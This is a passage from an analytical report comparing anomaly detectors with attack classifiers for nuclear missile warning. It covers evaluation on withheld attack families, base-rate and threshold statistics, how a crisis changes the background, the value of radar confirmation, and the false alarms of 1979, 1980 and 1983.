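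Both 2026 searches also depend on a second stage that learns from the data being examined, much like the method of Kuusela and colleagues. The main sensitivity test by Cheng and colleagues had about 730 signal collisions among 528,000 ordinary ones. An attack with ten missiles would give the second stage far too little to learn from. The first stage does not have this problem, so designers could combine the two approaches by using varied simulated attacks to learn which measurements matter and then applying an anomaly detector to those measurements.

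### When known anomalies make detection worse

Training on examples of some attacks can also reduce a detector's ability to find others. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, measured this with six models and three real datasets. In each test, they chose one class of data as normal and trained a detector on it alone. They then trained a second version with examples of one kind of anomaly added, and compared how well the two versions detected each of the other kinds.

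One dataset recorded the misuse of mobile-phone frequencies. When the added examples were of a kind of misuse that resembled normal use, the detection rate for that kind and a similar one rose from almost zero to more than 93%, but the rate for two other kinds fell by more than 50%. The average over all four kinds could still have looked like a clear improvement.

The effect depended on how similar the added anomalies were to normal data. In a dataset of clothing images, with tops as the normal class, adding shirts improved the detection of pullovers, but the detection of some dissimilar items, such as boots, stayed the same or got much worse. Adding sneakers, which look nothing like tops, raised the detection rate for sneakers, sandals, boots and bags to 80% or more and hardly affected the rest. Adding both shirts and sneakers helped with most classes but still made trousers harder to detect.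 Ye and colleagues suggest that adding anomalies close to normal data changes the model's scores a great deal, with uneven effects on everything else.

Designers of missile warning systems would most like to add training examples of attacks that an anomaly detector misses, such as a single missile on a path much like a test flight. But in these experiments, adding examples of that kind most harmed detection of other anomalies. Adding large salvos should be safer but less useful, because a detector is more likely to find those anyway.

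*Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) found a similar bias in images of coloured handwritten digits. A classifier trained on only some of the real anomalies, the blue ones, had an AUROC of 0.75 on the full range of anomalies. The same kind of classifier reached 0.98 when its second class came from a separate collection of images, a technique called outlier exposure, even though those images were not examples of the anomalies in the test. Wahyudi and colleagues similarly found that unrealistic artificial defects can be useful as a contrast to normal data, even when they are a poor guide to what real defects look like.

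A designer who expects a novel attack should give more weight to the experiment by Ye and colleagues than to broad benchmarks, even though the experiment covers far fewer datasets. Ye and colleagues tested on kinds of anomaly that were absent from training. ADBench, which Han, Hu and colleagues published in 2022, compared 30 algorithms on 57 datasets. Among the methods that use no labels, none was significantly better than all the others. Labels for just 1% of the anomalies were enough for most methods that can use labels to beat the best method that uses none. But the labelled anomalies came from the same pool as the test anomalies, so this result is about detecting more anomalies of the same kinds and does not conflict with the results of Ye and colleagues.

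### Attacks that look routine

An anomaly detector cannot find an attack that looks routine, such as a single missile disguised as an announced test, no matter how much peacetime data it is trained on.

If an attacker's launches look so ordinary that no observation is more than ten times as probable under the attack as in peacetime, the detection rate can be at most ten times the false-alarm rate. This follows from adding up the probabilities of all observations that raise an alarm. For example, if one harmless track in a thousand raises an alarm, the system detects at most 1% of these attacks. The same limit applies to attack classifiers, even one trained on a perfect simulation of the attack.

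A classifier can still do better than an anomaly detector below that ceiling. Suppose, in the earlier one-feature example, that an attack always produces a brightness z between 0 and 0.1. About 4% of peacetime tracks fall in this band, so an attack track is 25 times as likely as a peacetime track to fall there. A classifier trained on this exact attack could detect up to 2.5% of the attack's tracks at the same false-alarm rate. The anomaly detector would detect none, because these values are among the most ordinary in peacetime.

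Detection becomes much easier when there are many such tracks. Nachman compares an anomaly that is strange by itself to a flying elephant, and a collective anomaly to more elephants than expected at a watering hole. Twenty tracks in a row with almost identical brightness would be a striking collective anomaly. Camouflage is therefore easiest for an attacker that needs only one or a few missiles. To disguise a salvo of hundreds, an attacker would first have to make launches of that size routine.

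An anomaly detector may also miss some attacks because they are simpler than peacetime activity. Amram and colleagues describe this bias in particle physics. An autoencoder trained on ordinary sprays of particles can identify the more complicated sprays from top quarks as anomalies, but one trained on top-quark sprays struggles to flag ordinary ones because it can reconstruct them easily. Similarly, an autoencoder trained on an archive full of complicated conventional barrages could fail to flag a single missile with a simple trajectory.

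### Withholding whole families of attack

A fair comparison between the two approaches has to include attacks that neither model has seen. If designers split their simulated attacks at random into training and test sets, every test attack will closely resemble some training attacks, and the results will overstate how well the classifier detects new ones. Withholding one setting, such as a particular burn time, makes the test only slightly harder, as the physics results on missing masses show. The useful test is to withhold an entire family, such as all submarine attacks, train on the others and measure detection on the withheld family. Designers can repeat this for every family and report each result separately.

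*Building Machine Learning Challenges for Anomaly Detection in Science* (Campolongo, Chou and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of public contests based partly on this principle, which drew more than 600 teams. One contest asked entrants to find hybrid butterflies, the offspring of two subspecies. The training images contained all the subspecies of one species but only the most common type of hybrid. The test images contained other hybrids, including one from a second species that mimics the first. The training set had 2,001 ordinary butterflies and 91 hybrids, according to *Anomaly Detection for Hybrid Butterfly Subspecies via Probability Filtering* (2025), which describes one entry.

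Another contest used recordings from gravitational-wave detectors. Entrants received real noise, simulated black-hole mergers and a generic pulse representing poorly understood sources. The organisers hid other simulated signals in the test data. They used separate datasets for the public leaderboard and the final scoring, so teams could not tune their entries to the data that decided the winner.

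The contests' scoring allows too many false alarms for missile warning. For the butterflies, Campolongo and colleagues set the threshold so that 5% of normal images raised false alarms. At that rate, a warning system with 10,000 harmless tracks a month would raise 500 false alarms. Designers would have to run withheld-family tests at the threshold they intend to use, because a detector that does well at a 5% false-alarm rate may find almost nothing at 0.01%.

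Attack families withheld from training can still easily influence an anomaly detector through tuning. Developers have to choose the detector's features, network size and model type, and they cannot tell from peacetime data which choices detect attacks best. The obvious solution is to test several versions on simulated attacks and keep the best one, as Kim and colleagues did with known anomalies in their 47 datasets. Part of the detector's performance then comes from tuning on attacks that were supposed to be withheld.

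An anomaly detector trained only on peacetime data can still acquire the main weakness of an attack classifier, which is missing attacks unlike the simulated ones, if developers use simulated attacks to tune it. If every simulated attack changes the same feature, for example, tuning will favour a detector that monitors only that feature and misses attacks that change only other features.

Designers can reduce the problem by training the classifier on some families, tuning both models on others and keeping one for the final test. They should then rotate the families among these roles. Someone outside the team should hold the final family and score the models once, much as Caron and colleagues had another researcher score their secret data. If the designers adjust their models after seeing the result, that family is no longer unseen.

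Another weakness of simulated families is that they usually share a simulator. A classifier may detect the withheld family because its missiles have the same artificial quirks as those in training, and an anomaly detector may flag the quirks instead of the attack. As a partial check, designers could remove every recording of one missile type from an archive of real launches, train on the rest and test on the removed recordings. They could also train on data up to a certain date and test on missiles that first flew later. Either test would show whether the software recognises an unfamiliar missile, but not whether it recognises an unfamiliar attack.

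Even a perfect result on withheld families would be limited evidence, because there are so few of them. Suppose a detector finds all five families in a rotation. If those five were a random sample of all possible kinds of attack, the detector could still miss up to 45% of kinds, at 95% confidence. But the sample is not random, because the designers chose attacks they could imagine, and an adversary would have reason to choose one they had not imagined.

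## False alarms: base rates, thresholds and a changing background

Analysts can count a warning system's false alarms from its recordings, but they can't measure how well it detects a nuclear attack. Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, about one every seven minutes, according to Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*. There are some 1,200 false alarms for every real event.

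### A classifier trained on real missiles

The Space Force has tried to reduce the number of false tracks with a project called False Track Reduction using Machine Learning. A team at Space Systems Command proposed it in an internal contest and won $3 million towards a budget of $5.4 million. Northrop Grumman developed the software.

The software is an ordinary classifier rather than an anomaly detector or an attack classifier. It trains on real peacetime recordings of false tracks and actual missile tracks. It compares dozens of features of each track, such as motion, speed and altitude, and rates the track as real or false. It needs no simulated attacks because it only has to recognise a missile.

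Sodders reported that the method could remove 80% of false tracks without discarding any real event in a proof-of-concept study of more than 100,000 tracks. Northrop Grumman's product page, *Ground Systems*, gives 70%. At 70%, a crew would be left with about 1,950 false tracks a month, 50% more than the 1,300 left at 80%. Reim writes in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* that the 80% figure applies to tracks from the SBIRS satellites in geosynchronous orbit, so the two percentages may not describe the same set of tracks.

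Accounts also differ on what happens to a track that the software rejects. The Space Force wanted to reduce the false events "presented to operators". John Stengel, a Northrop Grumman executive, told the defence news site C4ISRNET that the system would still present a doubtful track to the operator for a decision. In Stengel's account, operators would still see a real missile that the software had wrongly rejected, but they would also have to review every false track, so the software would save them less work.

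The Space Force planned to accept the software for operations by March 2025, but there seems to be no public announcement that it did. In September 2025, a squadron at Buckley accepted the new FORGE processing software, which also uses machine learning. Space Systems Command did not mention the false-track project when it announced the delivery.

### How much a perfect score proves

When a study loses no real events, the strength of that result depends on how many real events it contained. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of losing none of n independent real tracks is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, so after n tracks with no losses, we can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

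At the operational ratio of 1,200 to 1, a set of 100,000 tracks holds about 83 real events, so the miss rate could be as high as 3/83, or 3.6%. If the developers added real events from many years, and the set held 10,000 of them, the upper bound would be 0.03%. The Space Force's account doesn't give the number of real events.

Taken literally, the ratio of 1,200 to 1 implies about five real events a month, which is hard to reconcile with other official figures. General James Dickinson, the head of US Space Command, said that more than 11,000 missile launches had been tracked since Russia invaded Ukraine, as Everstine reported in *Spacecom*. Even over the 21 months from the invasion to the Space Force's article, that is more than 500 a month. Some years earlier, an Air Force colonel said the satellites usually recorded more than 300 missile events and more than 10,000 "events of interest"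 a year, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. If the events of interest include the missile events, about 3% of them were real. At that rate, 100,000 events of interest would include 3,000 missiles, which would lower the bound to 0.1%. The officials were probably counting different things or at different stages of processing, so calculations that use the ratio of 1,200 to 1, including those below, are illustrations.

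The rule of three assumes independent trials, so forty launches of one missile type from one test range provide much less evidence than forty independent launches. The developers may also have set the threshold just low enough to detect every real track in the study, which would guarantee zero misses. The 3/n bound would still hold in that case, but only if the model had not trained on those tracks.

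The bound also applies only to missiles like those in the archive. Stengel said that when countries modify their weapons or build new ones, the developers have to add those weapons to the training scenarios. Until they do, the system could reject new missiles at a rate that the study could not have measured.

### Why most alarms would be false

Filtering false tracks makes a crew's work easier, but a detector that announces a nuclear attack has to meet a far stricter standard, because attacks are so rare. Let N be the number of harmless tracks a year, f the false-alarm rate per track, a the expected number of attacks a year and d the detection rate. The share of alarms that are real is then

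a × d / (a × d + N × f).

At 6,500 a month, N is about 78,000 a year. If the false-alarm rate is one in a million, which would be extraordinarily good for a learned model, the system would raise 0.078 false alarms a year, or about one every 13 years. If an attack is expected once in 1,000 years and the system is certain to detect it, there would be 0.001 real alarms a year, so only about 1% of alarms would be real.

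| False-alarm rate per track | Average time between false alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Data needed to confirm the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5 days | 0.001% | 2 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 15 months | 0.1% | 4 years |
| 1 in 1 million | 13 years | 1.3% | 38 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 128 years | 11% | 385 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 1,280 years | 56% | 3,850 years |

The detection rate has little effect on the share of alarms that are real. Lowering it from 100% to 80% reduces that share from 1.3% to 1.0%, while a tenfold cut in false alarms raises the share to 11%. The figure of one attack in 1,000 years is an assumption, and nobody can derive the true figure from an archive. The rarity of attacks affects anomaly detectors and attack classifiers alike, and designers have to correct for it when they turn a classifier's score into a probability.

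An alarm with a 1% chance of being real is still informative. Under the same assumption, the chance of an attack on any given day is about 1 in 365,000, so the alarm raises that chance several thousandfold. That increase justifies urgent checks by people and other sensors, but not a decision to retaliate.

The last column applies the rule of three to false alarms. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below one in a million, designers need three million harmless tracks without a single false alarm, which would take 38 years to collect. One false alarm would raise that to about 61 years. Designers can run old recordings through a new model instead of waiting, but 38 years of recordings would reach back to 1988. The satellites of that time belonged to the Defense Support Program, whose last satellite was launched in 2007, as Albon notes. A new model's results on their data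 would be weak evidence about its false alarms on data from today's satellites.

### Setting a threshold from peacetime data

Under both approaches, designers can set the threshold by ranking the model's scores on held-out peacetime tracks. With a one-year archive of 78,000 tracks, a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 puts the threshold near the 78th highest score. This method fails for a rate of one in a million, because the threshold is probably above every score in the archive.

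*Extreme-value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, can be used to extrapolate. *Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments* (2024) describes the theory's main method, peaks over threshold, for factory sensors. Designers choose a high starting level l and look only at the scores above it. Pickands, Balkema and de Haan proved that, for most common distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high level approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The result is similar to the central limit theorem, but applies to extremes instead of averages. The generalised Pareto distribution has two parameters, a scale σ and a shape γ, which describes how slowly the tail decays.

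If T tracks include T_l that score above l, and q is the false-alarm rate the designers want, the threshold is

l + (σ/γ) × [(q × T / T_l)^(−γ) − 1].

Suppose l is the score that 1% of the 78,000 tracks exceed, which leaves 780 peaks, and q is one in a million. If γ is practically zero, the threshold lies 9.2σ above l. If γ is 0.1, it lies 15.1σ above, and if γ is −0.1, only 6.0σ. The threshold therefore depends heavily on γ, which designers have to estimate from the 780 peaks, with a standard error of about 0.04. If they estimate γ as zero when it is really 0.05, and σ is the same, the system raises five times as many false alarms as planned, or one every two and a half years instead of one every 13 years.

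Published tests cover only much higher rates. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) uses this method to set thresholds for data streams and notes that it could in principle reach rates too low to count directly. However, it checks the results only at one in 100 and one in 1,000. Missile warning would need a rate a thousand times lower than the lowest one tested.

The fitted curve also describes only the kinds of event that produced the peaks. If nearly all of the highest 780 scores come from sunlight on cloud, a pipeline explosion or a new kind of sensor fault could produce scores far higher than the curve predicts.

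*Conformal* methods avoid assumptions about the shape of the tail. They compare each new track with n held-out peacetime tracks, known as the calibration set, and compute

p = (1 + number of calibration tracks that score at least as high) / (n + 1).

The system raises an alarm when p is no higher than the permitted false-alarm rate. If the new track is harmless and comes from the same conditions as the calibration set, it is equally likely to take any position in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm can't exceed the permitted rate. This holds for any model, although a badly trained one will detect little.

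The smallest possible conformal p-value is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration tracks, so a system calibrated on one year's 78,000 tracks can never raise an alarm if the permitted false-alarm rate is one in a million. It needs 999,999 tracks, which take about 13 years to collect. Even then, the conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets that the designers might have drawn. For the particular set they have, there is a 37% chance that the true false-alarm rate is above one in a million and a 5% chance that it is above three in a million. It takes 38 years of tracks to be 95% confident that a particular threshold keeps the rate to one in a million.

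A conformal threshold can also meet its target false-alarm rate on average but exceed it in particular conditions. If all the false alarms come from the few weeks a year when the sun is at a bad angle for the sensors, the yearly rate may still match the target while crews learn to distrust the system during those weeks. Designers can calibrate the threshold separately for each set of conditions, but each set then needs its own million tracks.

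Overlapping scores are another difficulty for detectors that score groups of launches. A system that counts launches over the past ten minutes and updates every minute produces 525,600 scores a year, and neighbouring scores share nine minutes of data. One burst of activity can therefore push ten scores in a row over the threshold. If each score has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, such a burst of alarms would occur about once in 19 years, whereas treating the scores as independent would suggest one alarm every two years. *Data-Driven Threshold Machine* (2016) handles this correlation by modelling the highest score in the whole sequence. Because of the overlap, a year of these scores also provides much less evidence than half a million independent observations would.

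### Unfamiliar events and look-alikes

Even at the same false-alarm rate, the two approaches raise false alarms over different events. An anomaly detector's false alarms come mainly from harmless events unlike those in its training data, such as a new type of industrial fire, while an attack classifier's come mainly from harmless events that resemble a simulated attack, such as a test salvo from submarines.

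Look-alikes recur, so the archive gives some idea of how often to expect them. Novelties are by definition missing from it, but a method developed by the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing can estimate how common they are. The chance that the next observation belongs to a kind never seen before is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. Suppose analysts sort a year's 78,000 false tracks by cause and find 30 causes that occurred only once. About one track in 2,600 should then have a new cause, or about 30 tracks next year if the total is similar. If an anomaly detector raises an alarm on 1% of these, they alone will cause a false alarm about every three years, which is about four times the target rate of one in 13 years.

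The remedies for false alarms also differ. When an anomaly detector raises a false alarm over a new kind of event, designers can add the event to the training data, and the detector will probably treat the next one as normal. Each new kind of event then causes one or a few false alarms. Adding a harmless event that resembles an attack to a classifier's peacetime class helps only if some feature separates the two. If a test salvo matches a simulated attack in every measured feature, designers must find a new feature, such as an official launch notice, accept the false alarm, or raise the threshold and miss the simulated attacks that score about the same.

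### When a crisis changes the background

All these methods assume that future harmless tracks will resemble past ones, which would probably not be true in a crisis between nuclear powers. Armies move mobile launchers out of garrison, submarines leave port, and forces hold exercises to signal resolve. If fighting has started, conventional missiles are also being fired. Crews may also point the steerable satellite sensors at different places, which changes the recordings even where nothing on the ground has changed.

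The false-alarm rate can rise sharply even if the model scores each kind of event as before. If the ratio of 1,200 to 1 is accurate, the archive has about 65 real launches a year. If one harmless launch in 1,000 scores above an attack classifier's threshold and nothing else does, the system raises a false alarm about once in 15 years. In a conventional war with 200 launches a day, the same model with the same threshold would raise one about every five days.

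A changing background matters most when the threat is greatest. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack in one tense week is 1 in 100. If the false-alarm rate stayed at one in a million tracks and the number of tracks did not change, an alarm that week would have an 87% chance of being real. With 200 conventional launches a day, an alarm would have less than a 1% chance of being real. A commander who knew only the peacetime record might still believe the 87% figure.

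Some evidence from the Cold War supports this. Hayes cites figures showing that as tension rose in the early 1980s, routine conferences over missile detections more than doubled from their late-1970s level, and conferences to evaluate possible threats increased fourfold. Six of these events led to a threat assessment conference. The figures don't show whether the increase came from more activity in the sky, more nervous crews, or both.

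Recent wars have produced events with no precedent in the archive. *Missile Warning Center Passes the Watch in Change of Command Ceremony*, published by the US military's media service, DVIDS, reports that the US Missile Warning Center gave the first notification of the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, when two nuclear-armed countries exchanged missile and drone strikes for the first time. These strikes would have been new to an anomaly detector, but they were benign only in the narrow sense that nobody used a nuclear weapon. They could also have closely resembled the training data of a classifier built on a simulated war between the two countries.

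Many missiles at once can strain a warning system even when it identifies each one correctly. When Iran fired hundreds of missiles and drones at Israel in April 2024, American warnings went out with delays. Lieutenant General Doug Schiess told a conference that "it wasn't good enough", as Davis reported in *Space Force and Air Force Leaders Discuss Missile Defense Strategy*. Crews revised their procedures and were much faster when Iran attacked again in October.

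Designers could let the threshold adapt. *Beyond Static Thresholds* (2025), which concerns floods of connection requests on mobile networks, recalculates an extreme-value threshold at every time step. *Causally-Constrained Probabilistic Forecasting for Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) also updates its threshold as data arrive, then multiplies it by a constant. Unless that constant is 1, users can no longer infer the expected false-alarm rate from the chosen tail probability. An adaptive threshold would rise as a conventional war intensified, which would limit false alarms, but it would also rise during a build-up to a nuclear attack.

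Another option is to keep the operators' workload constant. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (2017) sets the cut-off for p at the number of alerts that operators can handle divided by the number of observations. A crew that can examine 10 of its 214 tracks a day would use a cut-off of about 0.047. If the number of tracks rose tenfold in the week when an attack was most likely, the cut-off would fall to about 0.0047. The crew could still keep up with its alerts, but a track would have to look ten times as unusual to trigger one.

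Designers can also use the same arithmetic to detect when the calibration has failed. If a model produces many more alerts than its threshold allows, it no longer fits the data. A rate of one in a million is too low to check this way during a crisis, but designers can monitor a much less strict threshold in parallel. At a threshold of one in 1,000, the system should flag about one or two tracks a week. Twenty in a week would be a clear sign that conditions had changed and that the stricter threshold was no longer reliable either. The count would not show whether the cause was a war, a new satellite or the start of an attack.

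Wartime recordings, which are now plentiful, also help because designers can use them to calibrate a separate threshold for days of heavy conventional fire. But they probably contain very little data from a confrontation in which two large nuclear powers put their forces on alert at the same time.

The background also changes when the system is upgraded. Stengel told C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks, and SciTec presents greater sensitivity as a main benefit of its FORGE software. Each major upgrade therefore makes part of the calibration data obsolete, and the 38-year count must restart unless designers can convert the old recordings convincingly.

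### Two policies for the same satellites

How many false alarms are acceptable depends on the costs of each kind of error. The rule that minimises expected cost is to raise an alarm when an observation is more probable under an attack than in peacetime by a factor of at least

(odds that the track is harmless) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss).

Suppose that in a war zone one suspicious track in ten is a real missile, and that failing to warn troops is 100 times as bad as sending them to shelter for nothing. The required factor is 9/100, or 0.09, so crews should report even tracks that look much more like background than like a missile. For strategic warning, if the odds against an attack are ten million to one and the two errors are equally bad, the required factor is ten million.

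Strategic Command's instruction SI 534-16 follows this logic without giving numbers. It accepts more false reports in theatre warning for the sake of speed but requires strategic warning to be unambiguous. In line with these priorities, Strategic Command calls a theatre operator's failure to release a report of a qualifying missile a "mission failure", whereas a false report requires a cancellation message and a call to the users.

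Theatre crews may also relax their safeguards in a crisis. In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to release a missile report, which prevents accidental releases. During a crisis or war the site commander may allow release with one action, which saves time but removes a check when operators are busiest.

The two policies are hard to keep apart because the same infrared satellites and control station serve both, though the station sends theatre and strategic data over separate networks. A single learned model could also serve both, with a low threshold for one network and a very high one for the other, but a fault in the model would then affect both. Hayes worries that theatre-level errors could now spread quickly into the global system, which he contrasts with the looser links between regional commands in the 1980s. He also doubts that strategic warning can be "unambiguous",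 and calls designing procedures around that idea "likely often misleading if not delusional".

### What a second sensor adds

Dual phenomenology, which means confirming an infrared warning by radar, seems to reduce the amount of data needed. If an infrared model and a radar model each raise a false alarm on one harmless track in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will raise a false alarm on the same track one time in a million. Designers can verify each model's rate in about two weeks, whereas verifying a rate of one in a million directly would take 38 years.

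The multiplication fails when errors share a cause. In general, the probability that both are wrong is the first model's error rate multiplied by the second model's error rate *on the tracks that the first got wrong*. Suppose that 1% of the infrared model's false alarms have a cause that is sure to mislead the radar model as well. The joint rate is then

0.001 × (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000011,

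which is eleven times the rate under independence. The system would raise a false alarm about every 14 months instead of every 13 years. To rule out a shared cause that affects 1% of infrared false alarms, designers would need about 300 of those alarms with radar data for each, and no case in which the radar was wrong too. At 78 false alarms a year, that takes almost four years.

Aurora might cause false alarms in both infrared satellites and radar, because it appears on Strategic Command's list of sensor noise and can also reflect radio waves. Sunlight on cloud would not, since it produces no radar echo. If designers train the infrared and radar models on the same simulated attacks, both may misclassify the same harmless event as an attack. Shared software, a shared data link or one wrong entry in a launch schedule could also cause errors in both systems. The organisation is partly shared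 as well, since one Space Force unit, Mission Delta 4, operates the infrared satellites and two types of ground radar, according to Space Operations Command.

The most important shared cause of false alarms is a real rocket. A test launch, a space launch or a conventional strike produces both a hot plume and a radar echo, so both sensors correctly detect a rocket. Radar confirmation is very good at removing false tracks but much less useful against these look-alikes, which are the main source of false alarms for an attack classifier. It helps with them only by improving the estimate of where the missile is heading. For an anomaly detector, it removes false alarms from novelties such as strange fires, but not from a new rocket.

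Requiring two sensors also lowers the detection rate. If two models each detect 95% of attacks and their misses are independent, only about 90% of attacks will be detected by both. Gaps in coverage can reduce this further. Strategic Command rates a type of sensor "green" when it covers at least 75% of the threat area, so infrared and radar might both be rated green when as little as half the area is covered by both.

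In a war, the system may have no radar data at all. *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Iran had struck radar systems, satellite communications and aircraft at American bases across five Gulf countries. General Whiting later confirmed that "key radars" had been hit, according to *Iran war reveals protection of space assets on bases has to ‘evolve’* (Novelly, 2026). The northern radar sites that watch for intercontinental missiles were not among these targets, but an attacker would have good reason to blind them too. Designers must decide in advance what the system does when a radar stops sending data. If it still requires radar confirmation, it may never raise the alarm. If it accepts the infrared model alone at its old threshold of one in 1,000, it will raise 78 false alarms a year even with a peacetime background, and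 the loss of the radar will make each one harder to dismiss.

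## Four past false alarms and how each approach would have scored them

American crews held 2,159 routine missile display conferences in the first half of 1980, more than in all of 1979, according to Hart and Goldwater. They held another 69 conferences over detections that might have threatened North America. From the start of 1979 to June 1980, only four events led to a threat assessment conference. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, lists a fifth, on 6 June 1980, but a reconstruction by the research project Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023) treats that entry as an apparent error.

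Two of the four events involved real objects. One was the Soviet test of March 1980, and the other was an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit, which a radar reported in October 1979 as a submarine-launched missile. Odom (1979), a White House aide, recorded that day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the radar's report carried "high confidence" and put the impact 150 nautical miles off Oregon. The other two events began inside NORAD's computer system. Sensor readings and sensor adjustments led to about 3,850 conferences over those 18 months, and only two went as far as a threat assessment. Declassified records describe six occasions on which test data or faulty equipment produced false missile reports, and two of those six went as far as a threat assessment.

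There seems to be no published test of a learned detector on any historical false alarm, so the results in this table are inferences from the records' descriptions of the data. The table covers two of the American alarms and the two best-known Soviet and Russian ones.

| Alarm | Cause | Anomaly detector | Attack classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979, US | Exercise data in the live system | Alarm, unless it read only sensor data | Alarm, unless it read only sensor data |
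| June 1980, US | Faulty computer chip | Alarm, unless it read only sensor data | Probably an alarm, unless it read only sensor data |
| September 1983, USSR | Sunlight on high cloud (probable) | Probably an alarm | Alarm if the simulated attacks included small ones |
| January 1995, Russia | Research rocket | Alarm, unless it had the launch notice | Alarm if the simulated attacks included a lone missile |

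Neither approach would have avoided all four false alarms. These cases test only for false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score perfectly on them.

### November 1979: an exercise in the live system

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. A test scenario had entered the live warning display, according to an explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote for President Carter and Odom forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's crew could not immediately tell that the attack was false, but within a minute officers at other command posts noticed that the sensors did not support it. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, but the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected none. A threat assessment conference rejected the attack in under six minutes.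 NORAD still sent up ten fighters, and the President's airborne command post took off without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

According to the National Security Archive, software simulating an attack to test the computers somehow passed its output to the live display. Many accounts instead blame someone who loaded a training tape by mistake, which the Archive calls a distortion. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

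Neither approach would have raised an alarm if the model had received only satellite and radar data, but both would have if it had received NORAD's processed missile reports. Hundreds of launches within minutes are far outside anything in a peacetime archive. They would also have closely matched an attack classifier's training data, perhaps exactly if its designers had used the same exercise software to simulate attacks.

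Changing the threshold would not help, because any threshold low enough to detect a real attack would also produce a false alarm when an exercise imitates one faithfully. A second model trained to detect traces of simulation might identify a crude exercise, but probably not a realistic one.

Reading only sensor data is a weaker safeguard than the November case suggests, because test data can also enter at the sensor end. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two such errors on consecutive days in March 1980. In the first, a new radar's computer matched a simulated target to a real one. In the second, a switch in the wrong position at a satellite ground station in Australia sent test data out as real. Staff recognised both errors at once because a general was monitoring each test, and all users had received 72 hours' notice of the second. NORAD later moved its software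 testing to a separate $16 million facility.

### June 1980: numbers from a faulty chip

The next false attacks appeared on some command posts' screens but not on others. The table combines the counts in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) with those in a NORAD talking paper, Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980). Strategic Air Command controlled the nuclear bombers, and the alternate centre in Maryland backed up the Pentagon.

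| Date | Strategic Air Command | Pentagon | Alternate centre | NORAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 | none | 9,000 | none |
| 3 June | 2, then 200, later 2,020 | 200 | none | none |
| 6 June | 2,000 | 6 | 2,020 | none |

The first incident lasted six seconds and led to no action. On 3 June, Strategic Air Command ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The threat assessment conference ended 32 minutes after the first false reading, although NORAD had reported within about three minutes that its sensors showed nothing.

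NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. Investigators concluded that a faulty 46-cent chip had randomly replaced some zeros with 2s. But Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces points out that random 2s do not account for displays of 6 or 9,000 missiles, and Brown told Carter in July that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected chip fail again.

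Officers gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons for rejecting the data: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts had different numbers. A model reading raw sensor data would have had nothing to score. An anomaly detector reading the messages would have raised an alarm when the first 2 appeared, because the count fields normally contained only zeros. An attack classifier that looked only at the latest count would probably have raised an alarm when it reached 200.

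A classifier that received the full sequence of messages from every post might have done better, since the posts would agree in a well-simulated attack. But its peacetime class would have contained no equipment faults, because NORAD kept no records of them before June 1980, although it estimated that they happened two or three times a year. Trained only on peacetime zeros and consistent attacks, the classifier would have had to extrapolate to faulty messages.

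Simple rules would have been more reliable here than either model. One rule could compare the counts at different posts and report an equipment fault if they disagreed. Another could check whether the missiles had had time to arrive. On 3 June, about 15 minutes after the first false reading, a display showed 220 intercontinental missiles as already landed, although such missiles take about 30 minutes to arrive and nobody had detected their launch.

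A rule or model built around a known fault can miss a similar one. After the false alarm of 3 June, NORAD changed its software to recognise the error if it recurred. A similar error occurred three days later, and the Department of Defense found that the changed software did not immediately identify it. A detector retrained on the 3 June messages could have failed in the same way.

### September 1983: sunlight on cloud

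Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet bunker south of Moscow received a warning that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile. Four more warnings followed. All five came from Oko, a network of infrared satellites that the Soviet Union had connected to its command system only that year.

The usual explanation is that sunlight reflected off high clouds. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) supports this with a reconstruction of the geometry. Oko satellites viewed American missile fields at a grazing angle so that missiles would appear against the black of space and the atmosphere would absorb most reflected sunlight. At the moment of the alarm, a line from the satellite Cosmos 1382 through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main missile field, pointed at the Sun. High clouds there could have reflected sunlight towards the satellite,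 with little air above them to absorb it, but the reconstruction does not prove that the clouds were present.

The officer in command, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, mainly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today.

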